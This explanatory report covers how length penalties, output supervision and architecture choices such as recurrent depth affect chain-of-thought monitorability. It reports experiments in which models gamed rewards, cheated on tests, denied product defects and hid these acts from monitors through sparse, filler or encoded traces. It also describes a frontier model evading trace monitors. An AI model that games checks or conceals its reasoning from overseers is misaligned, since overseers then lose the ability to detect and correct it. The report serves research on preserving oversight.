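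Repairing the 100-step model might be a better use of the method. With a budget of 0.5, repair recovered 58.9% of the monitorability loss on GPQA-Diamond and kept 76.8% of the token savings. The average trace scored 3.721 and the median trace had 486 tokens. No unrepaired model had traces of similar length, so it is unclear how much effect the reward had apart from the change in length. Doubling the budget to 1 recovered 74.6% of the loss but kept only 37.5% of the savings. On AIME, the same change raised recovery from 11.5% to 54.4% and lowered the share of savings kept from 61.3% to 21.1%.

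Repair makes the most sense for a developer who has a heavily compressed model and no earlier version to return to. A developer still training a model should first try using a weaker length penalty or stopping training earlier, and use repair only if it does better at the same trace length.

### Models that had learned to hide cheating

Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair models that concealed bad behavior. They first rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for writing programs that passed two visible tests and for producing traces in which a monitor detected no cheating. The resulting model often passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and its traces rarely revealed this. They then replaced both rewards with the information reward and trained the model further.

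| Measure | Before repair | After repair | After repair without the χ² limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Programs that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other programs the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The model cheated less, and the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating, though it still missed most. Without the χ² limit, the model cheated even less, but it often wrote incorrect programs, and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

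In the other experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and to keep its intention out of its trace. After repair, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of responses about real defects, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Results varied considerably between runs. Without the χ² limit, the denials stopped. The limit preserves the behavior that each trace led to before repair, which here included some of the denials.

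Both models changed their behavior as well as their traces. Anwar and colleagues call it revelation when a model keeps cheating but its trace now shows it, and replacement when the model adopts a different trace and a different output. To distinguish revelation from replacement, they gave the repaired coding model's traces to the same model before repair. It wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time with those traces, compared with 12.0% with its own. The traces had much the same effect before and after repair, so the improvement came mainly from replacement.

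In these tests, replacement made the models more honest, but the reward doesn't specifically favor honesty. A trace that openly plans to cheat can predict a program as well as one that plans an honest solution. The result may depend on which behaviors the model can already produce, so a developer would have to retest the repaired model's behavior. Anwar and colleagues created the concealment on purpose, and they say they don't yet know whether repair works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

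### Using the reward during training

The February paper used the reward to prevent concealment rather than undo it. Anwar and colleagues added it to the reward for the task, scaled by a factor *a* and capped at *b*:

R = task reward + min(a × r, b)

They gave each of three tasks a loophole. A coding task rewarded programs for passing two of three tests. A math task accepted any negative number as correct. A third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, rewarded any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one. They also rewarded the models for convincing a monitor that they weren't cheating. The table includes models trained with a reward that had no loophole and no monitor.

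| Task | Training reward | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Loophole and monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Coding | The same, with information reward | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Coding | No loophole | 92.1% | 7.0% | 78.3% |
| Math | Loophole and monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Math | The same, with information reward | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Math | No loophole | 90.2% | 2.6% | 23.6% |
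| Lean | Loophole and monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | The same, with information reward | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Lean | No loophole | 78.7% | 7.2% | 34.1% |

The information reward prevented most of the cheating in all three tasks, even though the models could still get a higher reward by fooling the monitor. This is a stronger result than the repair of the coding model, which still cheated on about a quarter of its attempts. But models trained with the information reward produced correct outputs 5 to 11 percentage points less often than models trained without a loophole. In separate tests without monitor pressure, the information reward could also lower accuracy, though careful tuning of *a* and *b* mostly avoided this.

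Trace length is a bigger obstacle for developers who want compression. Compared with traces from the models without a loophole, traces from models trained with the information reward were 1.46 times as long in coding, 1.91 times in math and 5.1 times in Lean. Much of the Lean text was drafting, and 53% of the traces contained the complete final output. Removing the copied passages changed monitor accuracy by at most 1.54 points in any task, so the monitors did not rely on them.

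The reward doesn't always lengthen text. In coding, raising the cap *b* shortened responses, perhaps because the model removed everything that didn't help predict the output. But high caps reduced the number of correct programs. A 3-billion-parameter model ended up with very simple traces and often failed to write any usable code.

### Gaming the reward

A model could try to earn the reward by stating its answer early and repeating it. To encourage this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that an evaluator would favor reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, while judged coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. They reported no meaningful difference in the average information score, and a judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grading in about 1% of traces. Repetition earns nothing if the other traces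 predict the same answer, but it takes few tokens, so a length penalty would do little to discourage it.

In another experiment, Qwen models had to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor that they would get them wrong. In one of five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model and the information reward, the traces became heavily encoded. This run had the highest information score, but the model failed at the task. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't discourage encoded reasoning, because it uses the model's own ability to interpret the trace. They suggest calculating the probabilities with another model, which would not be able to decode the traces, though this would make the reward harder to estimate and train on.

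The χ² limit in the later method addresses the same weakness, but it works best if the model has no private code when the limit takes effect. A developer worried about shorthand from a length penalty would therefore want the limit in place before compression begins. Neither paper tested that combination. In the February experiments, the information reward competed with a monitor reward. In the October experiment on compression, the information reward was applied only after the length penalty had stopped.

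The cap on this reward could cause trouble if a developer also used a length penalty. In the coding experiment, *a* was 20 and *b* was 0.5, so a trace reached the maximum reward at an information score of 0.025. By the end of training, the average score was 0.030. Many traces could therefore have lost some information without losing any reward, and a length penalty would have pushed the model to remove that information to make them shorter.

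## Keeping length out of training

The remedies so far keep the length penalty and try to limit or repair its damage. A developer could instead leave trace length out of the reward. The model would then learn only from the quality of its results, so it would gain nothing by dropping an explanation or inventing shorthand. The developer would have to save tokens outside training or pay for them.

### What the tokens cost

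Suppose a service handles one million requests a day and each uses 10,000 reasoning tokens. At a list price of $20 per million tokens, those 10 billion tokens cost $200,000 a day. A length penalty that cuts traces by 60% saves $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of $50, the cost and the savings would be 2.5 times as high. A developer that runs its own model presumably pays less than list price, but the cut would free the same share of its hardware.

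The developer can save much of this money without a length penalty by spending fewer tokens on easy requests:

| Arrangement | Average reasoning tokens | Daily cost | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length traces for all requests | 10,000 | $200,000 | – |
| Length penalty that cuts traces by 60% | 4,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 2,000 tokens for 70% of requests, 10,000 for the rest | 4,400 | $88,000 | $112,000 |

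In the last arrangement, the hardest 30% of requests keep their full traces. But the developer must be able to identify those requests, and monitors have less to read on the other 70%.

### Budgets and effort settings

The simplest way to limit length after training is to ask for brevity in the prompt, but models often ignore the request. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on coding tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. On several combinations of model and task set, the model spent all its tokens on reasoning in more than half of its attempts and never wrote an answer. In 94% of these failures, the trace was stuck in a repetitive loop.

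Asking the models to reason for at most 8,000 tokens clearly reduced the share of traces above that length in only one model, OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%. A prompt to consider only key points, such as inputs and edge cases, cut Qwen3-8B's failures from 21.4% to 3.6% of tasks while its accuracy stayed similar. The same prompt and a request to be concise each lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points, although that model had rarely run out of tokens.

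A developer with access to the generation process can enforce a token limit instead. When the trace reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. With a suitable limit, CodeReason-7B's accuracy rose by almost 20 points, because it now gave answers where it used to loop. Llama-R1-8B's average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900, and the tokens it used per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. Twist and colleagues picked the best limit for each model after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one in advance would probably see smaller gains. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model that also reads images. Limits between 2,000 and 12,000 tokens sometimes gave better accuracy than unrestricted reasoning, possibly because they stopped loops.

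The token budget has to leave room for the answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens in total for each grade-school math problem. It spent all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

An enforced budget puts no optimization pressure on the trace, because the model never learns from it, so the text before the cut should be as readable as usual. But the cut can remove important reasoning. If the full postage trace had stopped after the model wrote that repairing the code "would take a while", the model might still have hard-coded the three prices, and the trace would not have contained the decision. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a safer kind of cut, which stops the model once its output has stabilized. By then, the trace is more likely to include the reasoning that led to the answer.

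Many commercial models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Users choose it after training, but the model may have learned to follow it through a length reward. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning methods for keeping a model within a budget typically add a length penalty or cut off responses at the limit. L1 is an example. An effort setting therefore keeps length out of training only if the developer taught the model to follow it some other way.

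### A short copy beside the original

A separate model can summarize each reasoning trace after it is finished. Users see the summary, and monitors read the original. This gives users less to read without rewarding the reasoning model for brevity, but that model still has to generate the full trace. The summarizer also uses more compute, since it has to read 10,000 tokens and write a few hundred more for every request.

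Summaries save money when a model has to reread its earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, writes a 2,000-token trace at each, and rereads all its earlier traces before the next. Over the whole task, it rereads 90,000 tokens. With 300-token summaries, it would reread 13,500. The summarizer would read 18,000 tokens and write 2,700, bringing the total to 34,200. Keeping the originals for monitors is also cheap, since a million traces of 10,000 tokens take up about 40 gigabytes at four characters per token.

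The summarizer can still influence the trace if the developer uses it during reinforcement learning, because the model's success then depends on what the summaries keep, and training favors traces that summarize well. Adding the summarizer only after training avoids this, but the agent then has to work from a kind of text it did not train on.

Outside researchers also lose access to the original reasoning when a developer publishes only the short copy. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their interfaces show only summarized reasoning. Developers who do this have to run the monitors themselves or give auditors the originals.

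### Length pressure without a length penalty

A model can still have reasons to be brief after the length penalty is removed from the reward. Training runs need a maximum response length, and an attempt that reaches it without an answer usually counts as a failure. If a model needs 17,000 tokens for its most careful solution and the maximum is 16,000, training reinforces only its shorter solutions. ThinkPrune deliberately uses this effect to shorten reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* counts the need to fit a trace into the model's maximum context as an incentive to compress, even when shorter reasoning isn't the goal.

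The pressure depends on how many attempts reach the cap. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) set the cap at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of attempts exceeded it at the start of training. They applied it even to the models they trained without a length penalty. A developer could leave truncated attempts out of training instead of scoring them as failures. That would stop penalizing long attempts, but a correct solution that ran past the cap would still earn no reward.

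Fine-tuning on the shortest correct traces brings length back into training more directly. The developer generates several solutions to each problem, keeps the shortest correct one and trains the model to imitate it. No reward depends on length, but this procedure would still select the cryptic trace from the four postage examples. *ShorterBetter* (2025) uses a reward for the same purpose. It defines a problem's optimal length, without considering a reader's needs, as the shortest length at which the model has at least a set probability of giving a good enough answer.

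Selecting short examples may not even save tokens. Nohara and colleagues tried a related method called GFPO on two small models, generating 16 responses to each prompt and training only on the eight shortest. Average response length rose during training and exceeded that of a model trained without length control. The researchers suspect that discarding long responses removed the long wrong ones, which could have taught the model to avoid rambling. GFPO's inventors had reported shorter outputs, and Nohara and colleagues tested only the simplest version of the method.

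Traces can also shrink for reasons unrelated to any preference for brevity. In a preliminary run, Nohara and colleagues updated the model many times on each batch of attempts, and both length and accuracy fell. With one update per batch, length rose and accuracy stayed stable. Developers who remove the length penalty should therefore still track trace length.

### Whether traces stay grammatical by default

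One argument for keeping length out of training is that the model should then mostly keep the language it started with. A model first learns to write from human text, most of it grammatical, and reinforcement learning on results rewards neither good grammar nor bad. A length penalty rewards dropping articles, connecting words and full sentences, because they all use tokens. Emmons and colleagues found high legibility scores in five models, which fits this argument, but the scores don't measure how much length pressure each model had been under.

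R1-Zero is an exception, since it mixed Chinese with English although its reward did not favor short traces.

It is less clear whether compression explains the strange language in OpenAI's o3. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites o3's phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and asks why a model would write the same word twice if it were saving tokens. The commenter thinks o3's language drifted because nothing kept it close to a human style. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* describes a small experiment that also counts against compression as the cause. Neither settles the question. OpenAI says it puts no direct pressure on the style or content of traces during reinforcement learning, but that statement doesn't mention length.

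*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* provides more controlled evidence. The project trained distilled DeepSeek models on math and produced gibberish without rewarding brevity. The researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and added a small reward for variety. On grade-school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept or improved its accuracy while its traces filled with stray code fragments and characters from many scripts. The steps needed for the answer remained in plain English between them, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. Little or no gibberish appeared at a temperature of 1.3 or without the reward for variety.

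The same researchers then tried to produce cryptic reasoning with tight token budgets and mostly failed. They gradually lowered the budget of a 7-billion-parameter model until its responses averaged about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was generally legible. In another run, with a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model ended up mostly writing empty statements and guessing. For example, it wrote that two runners' speeds "are known" and then gave a wrong distance. The tight budgets removed the reasoning before they made it unreadable, but larger models may be better at compressing their reasoning without losing it.

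The argument therefore describes a tendency with exceptions. Leaving out the length penalty removes one incentive for shorthand, but developers still need to check legibility, keep sampling temperatures moderate and limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Claude models may need these precautions too. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Belshaw reads Anthropic's account of training Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a sign that the models were inventing an internal language, but his piece is a personal note and therefore weak evidence.

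### How pressure on answers reaches the trace

A developer could also penalize the length of the final answer and leave the trace alone. This saves little when most tokens are in the trace. If each answer in the earlier example were 500 tokens long, halving it would save $5,000 a day, compared with $120,000 from shortening the traces. Developers may still have reason to do it, since users may prefer concise answers.

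*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, shows why such a penalty might not stay confined to the answer. Suppose a model writes a trace z and then an output o in response to a prompt x. The output earns a task reward T and incurs a penalty P. In a simplified form, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights by

(T − P) × ∇log p(z | x) + (T − P) × ∇log p(o | x, z)

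Each ∇log p is the change in the weights that would make that piece of text more probable. The penalty reaches the trace by two routes:

- **Shared weights.** The second term is meant to change how the model writes outputs, but the same weights also write the trace. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize and make its traces look safe too.
- **Reinforced traces.** A trace that looks safe tends to lead to an output that looks safe. The first term therefore makes such traces more probable, even though no monitor has read them.

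The paper proposes a remedy for each. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output, like Kokotajlo's design but without the paraphraser, so the second term can't change the weights of the model that writes the trace. "Reward targeting" removes P from the first term, so only the task reward trains the trace.

The researchers tested both on three tasks, with ten training runs for each setting:

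| Task | What the output penalty targeted | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle whose answer is stored in the script that checks it (Qwen3-8B) | Mentions of the script or of reading it | Fewer mentions of reading the answer there, though the model still did so | No spillover, and training reward stayed high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned, with the same training reward |
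| Answer a question that only a hint gives away (Qwen3-4B) | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned, but training reward fell almost to zero |

The first and third tasks show concealment, because the model could succeed only by doing what its trace no longer mentioned. In the second, the model could have switched to a method that doesn't need the expanded derivative, so the penalty may have changed the reasoning itself. The paper claims that its remedies improve both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training, but they did so on only two of the three tasks. On the hint task, each remedy alone also preserved the mentions and lowered the reward.

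The penalties in the experiments all targeted particular content, not length, so it is an inference that a penalty on long answers would also shorten traces. The second route makes it plausible. Suppose one correct attempt has a terse trace and a 100-token answer, and another has a full trace and a 300-token answer. A penalty of 0.001 per answer token gives them rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and GRPO advantages of +1 and −1. Every token in an attempt shares its advantage, so training makes the terse trace more likely and the full one less likely. With reward targeting, both traces would get an advantage of 0 because both answers are correct, and only the answers would get +1 and −1.

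Pressure to write short answers could also have the opposite effect, leading a model to move its working into the trace, which would help a monitor. In the token-budget experiments on distilled DeepSeek models, one model did the reverse, planning its calculations in the trace and carrying them out in the answer. An experiment that penalized only answer length and measured the trace would show which effect is stronger.

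### Trace length and monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* gives the most direct reason to let models reason at length. It scores a monitor by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the behavior it looks for and correctly clears 90% of other cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common the behavior is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. When a test adds an influence such as a hint, researchers adjust the calculation for cases in which the model would have behaved the same way without that influence.

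*Monitoring Monitorability* applied this measure in 24 test environments and ran OpenAI's models at several effort levels. Monitorability generally rose as the traces got longer, and was generally low when the trace was short or absent. Monitors given only the trace did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers.

Trace length doesn't fully explain the scores. Among the models tested without tools, o3-mini had the best scores for its trace length, followed by GPT-5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading traces from their own family. A higher effort setting may also change more than the number of tokens, so the result doesn't prove that adding text to a trace makes it more useful.

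In one training experiment, OpenAI rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because the model wrote far less. Later in training, length stabilized but monitorability kept falling, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". A length penalty also rewards a model for writing less, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

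OpenAI also found a way to get more text only when someone needs it. After the model answered, researchers asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new reasoning trace. This improved monitorability, especially at low effort. The new trace helped more than the model's answer to the follow-up. If the service in the cost example asked a follow-up on 5% of requests and each follow-up produced 1,000 tokens, the extra output would cost $1,000 a day. The results are preliminary, and the model may not be able to recover reasons it never wrote down.

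### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also compared a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. It pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same math, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several effort levels and compared monitorability where the models were equally capable. In general, a developer could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller model at higher effort and get similar results with much better monitorability.

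Each token takes less compute on the smaller model, but the model generates enough extra tokens to need more compute in total. A developer accepts this extra compute to keep traces useful to monitors, and OpenAI calls it a monitorability tax. OpenAI also uses the term for the small loss of capability that results if the developer has a fixed amount of extra compute and spends it on the smaller model instead of on more reasoning by the large one.

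In an invented example, a large model answers a request with 2,000 reasoning tokens at $20 per million, which costs 4 cents. A smaller model reaches the same accuracy with 12,000 tokens at $5 per million, which costs 6 cents. The tax in money is 2 cents per request, or $20,000 a day at a million requests a day. If the smaller model were right 78% of the time and the large one 80%, the developer would also lose 2 percentage points of accuracy by using the smaller model.

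A likely explanation is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its thinking in its activations. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison has limits. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax might differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time, which could rule out the smaller model where users expect a quick reply.

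### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Leaving length out of training can also lower accuracy. In an ICML 2026 study, Nohara and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths or none. On many of the math and coding tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, their best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

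The researchers checked whether the longest responses failed only because they ran out of room. Doubling the limit in testing from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left the pattern unchanged. They then separated two things that determine accuracy. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of answers that differ from the most common one. An invented example with two problems and ten answers to each shows how the two can pull apart:

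| | Shorter traces | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem 2 | 3 correct, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 other | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The models in the study followed this pattern. With longer reasoning, their most common answer was correct on more problems, but their individual answers varied more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that this kind of inconsistency also makes traces less useful for predicting a model's answers.

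Accuracy does not always peak and then fall as length grows. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the math sets, it kept rising with length for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the other math sets, Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty did at least as well as the best penalized version. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that the best length was different for every combination of model and task, so no single target would suit them all.

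Cutting traces short at inference may not recover the lost accuracy. *Mid-Think* (2026) kept only a fraction of each trace from existing Qwen and DeepSeek models, and accuracy rose steadily with the fraction kept. Cutting a trace in half leaves the reasoning unfinished, which a model trained to use half the tokens has learned to avoid. Inference budgets helped most in the coding tests where models would otherwise have looped.

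A developer who wants long traces and reliable answers could generate several answers and take the most common one, which uses the higher mode accuracy without a length penalty. Generating five answers per request would raise the $200,000 daily bill to $1 million.

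## Reasoning that is never written down

Leaving length out of training lets a model write at any length, but it doesn't make the model write down steps it can work out internally. The other remedies share this limit. A legibility judge, language check or paraphraser can't act on a step that exists only in the model's activations. Rewarding traces that predict the output comes closest to encouraging the model to write down missing steps, but it rewards those steps only when the model's outputs vary.

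### Why stronger models can drop more steps

The better a model solves problems without a reasoning trace (its no-CoT capability), the more text a length penalty can remove before accuracy falls.

In the earlier example of Arora and Zanette's penalty, a correct trace received a reward of 0.76 at 1,200 tokens and 0.92 at 400 tokens. Suppose the model writes out every step in the longer trace and always reaches the right answer, while in the shorter trace it does most steps in its activations without writing them down. The shorter trace receives a higher average reward if its answer is right more than 83% of the time (0.76 / 0.92).

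| Model | Accuracy with the short trace | Average reward, short trace | Average reward, full trace | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 0.55 | 0.76 | Full trace |
| Stronger | 98% | 0.90 | 0.76 | Short trace |

The same penalty removes the stronger model's steps, lowering its accuracy by two points, but leaves the weaker model's steps in place. Experiments on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters may therefore understate how much of a frontier model's written reasoning a length penalty would remove.

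Researchers can measure a model's no-CoT capability, or how well it reasons without a written chain of thought, by turning reasoning off and making it answer immediately. The newsletter Understanding AI cites an independent test in which GPT-6 Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved half of the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%.

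The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can solve math problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which reports this result, estimates that Astra's general capabilities would account for only 5 to 9 minutes. AISI cautioned that it had little time for the analysis and that Astra may have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate the result. OpenAI doesn't offer the no-reasoning mode to the public, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

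### What makes written reasoning less necessary

In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI examined four influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. It tracked them through two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace. High controllability is a bad sign because a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of it.

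Better pretraining made models more capable without a chain of thought. OpenAI measures pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40%, then to more than 45%.

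*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT ability of models later trained from it. One likely reason is that human text often gives a result without the working, so a model has to do some of that working internally to predict the result. Newer models usually differ in size and design as well, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of perplexity. But it suggests that the problem will grow with ordinary progress in pretraining, even if a developer never penalizes length.

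OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written trace, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because a March 2026 study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The study measured controllability by giving a model a task and a rule for its trace, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", wrote it, noted the mistake, and then wrote it four more times.

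Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the model or on what the training rewards. Either way, developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep a model from controlling its trace.

The March study also gives a reason to worry about length penalties. OpenAI reported that models had less control over their reasoning traces as they reasoned for longer, so compression brings traces closer to the lengths that models control best. Anwar and colleagues likewise saw GPT-OSS-120B follow instructions about its reasoning more often after compression.

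OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that could answer without a trace may still write one out of habit, so high no-CoT capability shows only that written reasoning could disappear. High controllability doesn't prove that a model intends to deceive. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's tests.

### Recurrent depth

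Recurrent depth, in which a model uses some of its layers more than once before it writes each token, has caused more concern than any other architectural change. An ordinary Transformer has to write a token before it can send a result back to its first layer. A frontier model has around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 layer computations, each depending on the one before. A model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes, and it can carry results from one pass to the next only by writing tokens. If the model runs every layer twice per token, five passes are enough. This halves the minimum amount of text the calculation requires, even without training for brevity.

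Developers have good commercial reasons to do this. Understanding AI explains that a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run. It adds that Astra can often answer fairly easy problems directly and writes shorter traces than earlier models for harder ones.

If a model repeats its layers only a small, fixed number of times, it still has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. A model that could repeat them without limit could do all of that reasoning in vectors, long lists of numbers that researchers can't yet read reliably. None of the remedies for compressed text would apply to them.

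### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details the drop in monitorability mentioned earlier. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to include incriminating information in its trace, and more capable of controlling what it writes. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its trace 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

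Shorter traces explain only part of the decline in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was less monitorable than Sol for most output lengths, even when the monitor could also see the model's actions. Making Astra write as much as Sol would therefore probably recover only some of the loss.

Some tests produced no reasoning trace to improve. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning tokens. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that its trace was being monitored.

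OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a reasoning trace can help with a harmful plan without revealing it. Someone plotting a revolution could keep train times in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as the notebook didn't mention the revolution. Similarly, a model could write out a difficult but innocent-looking calculation while the decision behind the calculation stays in the model's activations. OpenAI's inference is most reliable when the harmful part of the reasoning is itself difficult.

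The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the model evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. A result from AISI also raises doubts about how well models from the same developer can monitor one another. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

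The trace may have given the monitor an innocent explanation for actions that looked suspicious on their own. But Exame notes that OpenAI does not give the number of records or explain the drop. AISI warned that models from one family may share blind spots. It could not compare other developers' models on the full traces because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process them only with OpenAI models. The result is a reason to test a monitor with and without the trace rather than assume that extra text always helps.

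### How much of the decline comes from the architecture

Pachocki replied to concerns about recurrent depth that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, changes in architecture since GPT-4 can't have reduced the minimum text needed for a given chain of computations by more than about half. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the trace.

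*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to capability gains but considers it too large to fit the earlier trend. The decline was also concentrated in tests where the model's reasoning could count against it, such as those involving destructive actions. Capability gains could still be the cause, because those tasks might also need less written reasoning. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could train otherwise identical models with and without repeated layers and compare their reasoning traces on the same tasks.

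A limit on depth also doesn't limit what a model learns to do within that depth. Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in what they can do without a chain of thought if one has had better pretraining. So Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the architecture but much less reassuring about monitorability.

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, made the strongest call for restraint. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on monitorability. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, the three argued that companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on it for safety.

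Taken literally, this would rule out recurrent depth, and if lower perplexity makes traces less necessary, it could also stop developers from deploying better base models until they found a way to compensate. Pachocki (2026) shares some of the concern. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. But he also thinks stronger models are needed to defend against other AI systems. The disagreement is over whether developers should stop making the problem worse until they have a replacement for trace monitoring, or keep building more capable models while they look for one.

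### Moving computation back into text

The only approach with published measurements is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI calls the drawback of this approach a monitorability tax. Developers could also design an architecture around the same idea. If a model had fewer layers per token and each token took less compute, it would gain more from writing than from computing internally. Developers could also cap the number of times the model repeats its layers. Either choice would make the model need more text to solve hard problems, but neither would guarantee that the text was readable or that it included the step a monitor needs. A model with few layers could still make a simple decision to cheat without writing it down.

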